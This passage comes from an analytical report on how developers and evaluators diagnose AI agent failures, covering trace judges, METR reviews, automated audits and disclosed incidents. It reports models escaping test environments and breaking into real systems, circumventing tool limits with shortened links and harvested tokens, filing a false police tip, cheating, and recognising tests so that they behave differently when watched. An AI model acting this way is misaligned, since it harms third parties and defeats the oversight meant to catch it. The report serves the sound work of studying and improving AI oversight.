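The results give some support to specialised training, as one would expect from Steinhardt's proposal for oversight assistants. A small model did at least as well as much larger general ones on a narrow task. It was trained on traces from older agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but improved the success rates of newer ones, which suggests at least some carry-over between generations. However, the training required human labels for nearly two thousand traces. At half an hour each, labelling them from scratch would take about 950 hours, though a team might not have to repeat this for every new model.

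The experiment provides much less evidence about general progress. The six judges are not a series of older and newer flagships, so their scores cannot establish a trend. The 2025 results cannot establish one either, because TRAIL, Who&When and TRAVERSE set different tasks. Even the comparison within one company's models is mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was more than twice as accurate as Gemini 3.0 Flash on software but slightly less accurate on terminal tasks. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had also replaced both of their models in the test with newer flagships, which may be better at diagnosing failures.

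### Letting the judge inspect the agent's files

A judge may do badly because it lacks evidence, not because it reasons poorly. In Fei and colleagues' study of research agents, one task was to search for the arrangement that minimised errors in a quantum computer. The agent submitted a program that printed a stored answer. The program also contained a real search, but the search ran only with an option switched on, and that option was off during grading. Only someone who followed the code could tell which part had produced the answer.

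Fei and colleagues therefore built a judge that is itself an agent, able to open all the files from a run and execute code. The judge must cover every stage of the research and support each finding with evidence such as a line number, a file name or an exact value. A separate program checks its report and sends it back if it is not thorough enough. The judge then matches its findings to the 45 failure patterns that the human experts had defined.

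On the 50 traces that experts had labelled, the agent judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.75 for individual patterns and 0.83 for the four broader causes. A single call to Claude Opus 5, which saw only the transcript, reached 0.53 and 0.62. The agent judge also found 81% of the patterns that the experts had marked, compared with 64% for the single call. Fei and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent judge's access to the files. That is plausible, but the agent judge also had a detailed rubric and a program checking its work, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

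The agent judge comes fairly close to the experts' kappa of 0.85, but the experts had used those same 50 traces to refine the taxonomy, so the test may be easier than labelling traces from a new kind of task.

The judge may also have behaved differently on the full set of 800 traces. Its published accuracy, precision and recall imply that, in the sample, the experts marked about 11 patterns per trace and the judge about 10. Across all 800 traces, the judge marked an average of 16. The sample may have contained unusually few failures, or the judge may have produced more false positives per trace on the full set.

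People agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on those that depend on what the agent was thinking. Fei and colleagues treat the group of patterns about depth of thought and adaptability as less certain. That group includes the most common pattern in the study, in which an agent notices a serious flaw in its work but reports its conclusion unchanged. The judge found this in 82.5% of traces. An agent's written admission of a flaw is easy to verify, but judging whether the flaw was serious enough to change the conclusion often requires an expert.

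### Half the traces within the budget

Money can also run out before a thorough automated diagnosis is complete. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace each failure from its origin to its visible symptom. A separate instance of the model read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields, including where the error began, whether any later evidence contradicted it, and what kind of safeguard could have caught it.

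The researchers used two datasets containing 203 traces in total. They excluded seven for being too long and completed 96 of the rest before reaching the limit of their budget. The three experts who created Who&When labelled all 184 of its failures in 84 hours. The experts recorded much less about each failure, so this comparison doesn't show that people are cheaper. But a team can't assume that a fast model will process every trace.

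Researchers also had to prepare the work by revising the instructions after a trial on 20 traces, in which Claude reported 14 points where the instructions did not fit what it found. Human annotators need similar rounds of discussion, and a new kind of agent could require another revision.

Wang and colleagues compared Claude's records with the human labels in Who&When. In 37 of 88 runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure before the step that the experts had called decisive. Both can be right, because an agent might adopt a false belief at step 3 and make the task unrecoverable by acting on it at step 9. The comparison therefore can't establish how accurate Claude's records are. Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs that had failed outright.

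The study did find crashes that the human labels had missed. In 26 of Who&When's 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of 25 of these runs, the experts had blamed an agent other than the one that crashed. The researchers added a field for such crashes after the trial and counted them by searching the raw logs for the relevant text.

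Those labels may be correct, since the runs could have gone off course before they crashed. But a developer who read only the labels might spend weeks improving the web-browsing agent without learning that a content filter had ended nearly half of the runs.

### What agreement between models can show

Several of these studies use one model to check another, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did with ErrorMap. High agreement sounds reassuring, but it says little about accuracy. Suppose each failure has one correct diagnosis. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of failures that two models diagnose correctly, and A the share on which they give the same diagnosis. Whenever they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, so

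|a₁ − a₂| ≤ 1 − A

If the models agree on 90% of failures, their accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points. But both could be right 95% of the time or only 30% of the time. The second case is realistic if models tend to make the same mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

Disagreement is more informative. When two models give different diagnoses, at most one of them is right, so

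a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 + A

If they agree on only 40% of failures, their average accuracy can't be higher than 70%.

Rahman and colleagues found such disagreement when they had two Gemini models classify mistakes that human annotators had already located. Kappa was 0.66 for ten broad families of mistake but only 0.30 for the 88 specific categories, so they based their conclusions on the broad families. In a separate check for dangerous actions, different judges counted between 3 and 14 apparently successful runs in which an agent had done irreversible damage.

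A broad error category such as "planning" may be enough for tracking how a model's errors change between releases. It helps a developer much less in deciding what to fix, because a planning error could mean that the agent skipped a step, ignored a time limit or chose an approach that could never work.

Evidence from outside the models is a better test of a specific diagnosis than another model's agreement. For example, a text search of the logs can confirm that a content filter stopped a run. When the logs contain no such evidence, a team can use the method from *TrajAudit* and let the agent resume from a corrected version of the blamed step. The diagnosis is supported if the agent succeeds clearly more often over several runs with the correction than without it.

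## Reports from developers and evaluators at release time

Developers can study a model's failures before anyone else because they have the traces and can start before release. Some also give outside evaluators early access. Developers publish part of what they find in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. These documents are the closest thing to a record of how failures are analyzed when a release date is near.

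### Four weeks before release, three months after

METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. Early access ranges from none to more than 20 working days, so this was relatively generous. METR had language models read GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), these models found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Part of METR's confidence also depended on OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. METR did not assess the risk of misuse or GPT-5's alignment (whether it behaves as OpenAI intends).

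Late changes to a model can also keep testers from properly evaluating the released version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer concludes that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was safe to release. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI says its own external testers confirmed the fix, though readers have no evidence of that beyond OpenAI's statement.

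METR has also reviewed developers' risk assessments after release, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) then examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report followed, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by METR (2026).

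| Subject of METR's review | Models covered | Published | Days later | Newer Anthropic flagship by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's summer 2025 report | Up to Opus 4.1, released 5 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 84 | None |
| February 2026 report, automated research | Up to Opus 4.6, released 5 Feb 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 92 | Opus 4.7 |
| Internal agents at four developers | In use until 16 Mar 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 | Opus 4.7 |
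| August 2026 report, misalignment | As of 15 Jul 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | 97 | Fable 5.1 |
| August 2026 report, automated research | As of 15 Jul 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 113 | Fable 5.1 |

Four of the five reviews appeared after Anthropic had replaced its flagship model. The time METR spent reviewing accounts for only part of the delay, since Anthropic first had to write the reports.

METR (2026) now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release, at least for risks from misalignment. Company-wide assessments can cover unreleased models that staff already use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was much more current than the reviews in the table. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks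 and identified three recent unreleased models. The last of these finished training in September or October, and METR published on 5 November. With enough access, outsiders can therefore publish an assessment within weeks of the newest model finishing training. But this assessment measured how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, which is a different task from diagnosing the models' failures.

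### Automated audits in system cards

Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Much of that work is now automated. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method, reports that Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model in a set-up much like Petri's, using about 1,150 human-written scenarios that cover roughly 30 aspects of behaviour. Reading every session at half an hour each would take one person 1,150 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

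People still write the scenarios, and the cards draw on other evidence too. Anthropic lists informal reports from pilot users, monitoring of internal use, and a review of training data. It also has Claude review the assessment. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and it monitors the model's full traces, including the written reasoning.

An automated audit makes it easy to compare successive models. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It later reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than an earlier Opus model on overall misaligned behaviour. (The Mythos models share system cards with the Fable models but have fewer safeguards against misuse in hacking.) Anthropic also wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", in a post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic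 Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In Mythos 5.1's card, for example, the company called one result on political influence campaigns inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets.

The cards also contain ordinary mistakes. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, the company removed an Opus 4.6 quotation that it had attributed to the new model, and updated an outside group's findings to match the latest version of that group's report. Haste could cause such errors, though any long document is likely to contain a few.

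### Three break-ins found and a fourth missed

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the news prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. At half an hour per run, one person would need about 70,000 hours to read them all.

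Anthropic began an automated search on 23 July, found suspicious traces, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The search quickly uncovered three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

But the search, which relied on AI agents, also overlooked a set of traces from runs with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these traces in August while collecting material for METR, and that they contained a fourth break-in. It happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. By the time anyone noticed, Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6 and three later flagships. A judge that was better at reading traces would not have found the break-in sooner, because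 the search never included these traces.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million traces. A first scan flagged 9.2 million traces with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. Even at one minute per trace, a person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to do the same. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

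Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to measure how often the scan misses incidents. A scan that detected only half of them would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the scan, so unfamiliar kinds of failure may be harder to detect.

All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete its task. Anthropic had described milder forms of these problems before, but had not found how serious they could become.

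UK AISI found similar behaviour with far fewer runs. It challenged Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A failure that occurs in a fifth of runs has a 95% chance of appearing within about 14 runs, so finding this one took relatively little reading, though it required a test in which the failure could happen.

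### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes less serious cases on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police site treated the message as spam, and it never reached the investigators.

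Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic took nine days to tell them after discovering the tip, so slow detection doesn't explain the whole delay.

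Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found the October cases through the trace review it began in July. That review started with cybersecurity tests, and the September scan, though much wider, was mainly a search for more break-ins. The tip came from an ordinary browsing task in which Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A search for hacking or deliberate deception could therefore easily miss the case, which probably explains much of the delay.

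Release speed explains less of this case, because Haiku 4.5 was about nine months old when it sent the tip. Anthropic had already had several release intervals to study the model.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of the other cases. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. Mythos 5 used access tokens from public web pages to reach data that normally required a fee. Several models, including Opus 5, which had the best audit results at its release, used link-shortening services to get around a limit on one of their tools.

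Anthropic attributes most of these cases to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many began with an unclear or impossible task, and the company is changing or removing training environments that encourage workarounds. Anthropic's analysis goes further than most of the automated studies because it groups failures across models, suggests a cause and leads to a change in training. If the explanation is right, later models should work around restrictions less often on new tasks.

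Anthropic has also built tools to block such actions. In a test, they blocked every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier Anthropic measure, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, and alerts a person. This could reduce the delay from months to seconds for the behaviours it covers. The classifier would probably not have blocked the police tip, because a model that fills in a form it should have left alone is not trying to escape.

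### METR's doubts about the evidence

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models, as of 15 July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Part of the argument assumes that experience with earlier Claude models carries over to new ones, so that if the earlier models had no severe hidden misalignment, the new ones probably don't either. Anthropic also acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

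Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

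METR describes this review as relatively lightweight. The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a fuller investigation might find better evidence or further gaps. But if limited ability is the main reason for thinking a model is safe, each more capable model weakens that reason, and developers need better evidence about how their models fail.

METR's November review of the same report shows how quickly one of these limits can change. When Mythos 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that the model was well below the company's engineers at AI research, and that METR's testing supported this. In November, METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from the July models low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The later review used much more internal data and covered an unreleased model,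 either of which could explain the change.

### What developers choose to publish

Anthropic had the right to redact both of METR's November publications. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative about the pace of research, but METR could still state its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other developers move faster. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review of misalignment, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

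Because of this control, a developer's reports are better evidence that a failure happened than that one didn't. A company has little reason to make up an incident such as a false police tip, but it has several reasons to keep quiet about one, and it can't report incidents it hasn't found. An expert quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents, either undetected or undisclosed.

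The number of disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to compare developers. Anthropic disclosed more after it began searching hundreds of millions of traces, and a company that had searched less might look safer. Comparisons may improve for the most serious cases. After the October report, officials in the Trump administration said that AI companies must now notify anyone affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

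Criticism has also come from David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned in October. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His judgement alone can't establish whether a particular report is accurate, but he knew how OpenAI prepared them.

### Models that recognise a test

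Even a developer that published everything could be wrong about a model that behaves differently in tests. Anthropic used to run invented scenarios to check whether its models would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. It decided not to publish the full results for Haiku 4.5. The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised tests without saying so. The system card, which Willison (2025) quotes, concludes that the results could not be trusted to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

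A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an audit of n sessions finds no instance of some behaviour, and the model recognises a share r of the sessions as tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the remaining sessions provide evidence, so the rule of three gives an upper limit on the behaviour's true rate of about

3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 2,300 sessions and r = 0, the limit is about 0.13%. If the model recognises nine in ten sessions as tests, the limit rises to 1.3%, and if it recognises every session, the audit provides no limit. The calculation favours the audit because it treats the sessions as random samples of real use. It also requires a value for r, and counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for r.

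In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. UK AISI has observed that frontier models are getting better at recognising tests, which suggests that the problem will grow.

A model can also do harm by mistaking real systems for a simulation, as Claude did in the four break-ins. In one of them, an unreleased model stopped when it realised its target was real. A model that believes it is in a harmless exercise may therefore behave worse than it would in ordinary use, so a bad test result can mislead as well.

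More realistic tests would help with both problems, but they carry their own risks. UK AISI's test was realistic partly because it had internet access, but that access also let it affect real people. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and Anthropic has suspended live access in its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour. In the meantime, models may more easily recognise their tests as tests.

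### Slowing or staging releases

Another remedy is to give analysts more time. In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the proposal, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gives a more urgent reason in the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects much faster progress within a year or two. Current training tends to produce models that pursue high scores, and penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later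 if they need to.

If the interval between releases doubled from seven weeks to fourteen, the team with 2,368 hours of new diagnosis would need four or five analysts instead of eight or nine. But more time helps only if analysts spend it on the right traces. Anthropic had seven months to find the January break-in, and its first search still missed it.

Companies have already delayed some releases. Amodei says that Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February but did not make models of that class generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking. Until then, a limited group of partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead because of the delay. This is also an argument against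 slowing down alone, because a company that waits may lose customers to a faster competitor. Amodei adds that a company at the frontier has far more influence on industry-wide safety practices.

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a limited set of organisations had access first, but paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days, according to The Next Web (2026). A few days is enough time to find common failures in those organisations' work, but not for people to read much about rare ones.

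Delaying a public release also doesn't slow model development inside a company. METR estimates that the capability scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The three recent unreleased models finished training one or two months apart. If a company released models less often but kept training them at this pace, outsiders would fall further behind its newest model.

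Amodei proposes to deal with this by having companies give embedded evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, including to training. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to the company, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Staffing may be the easiest of these problems to solve, but METR's study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks and its agreement to investigate the break-ins runs for at least eight, so keeping up with several developers at once would take many more evaluators.
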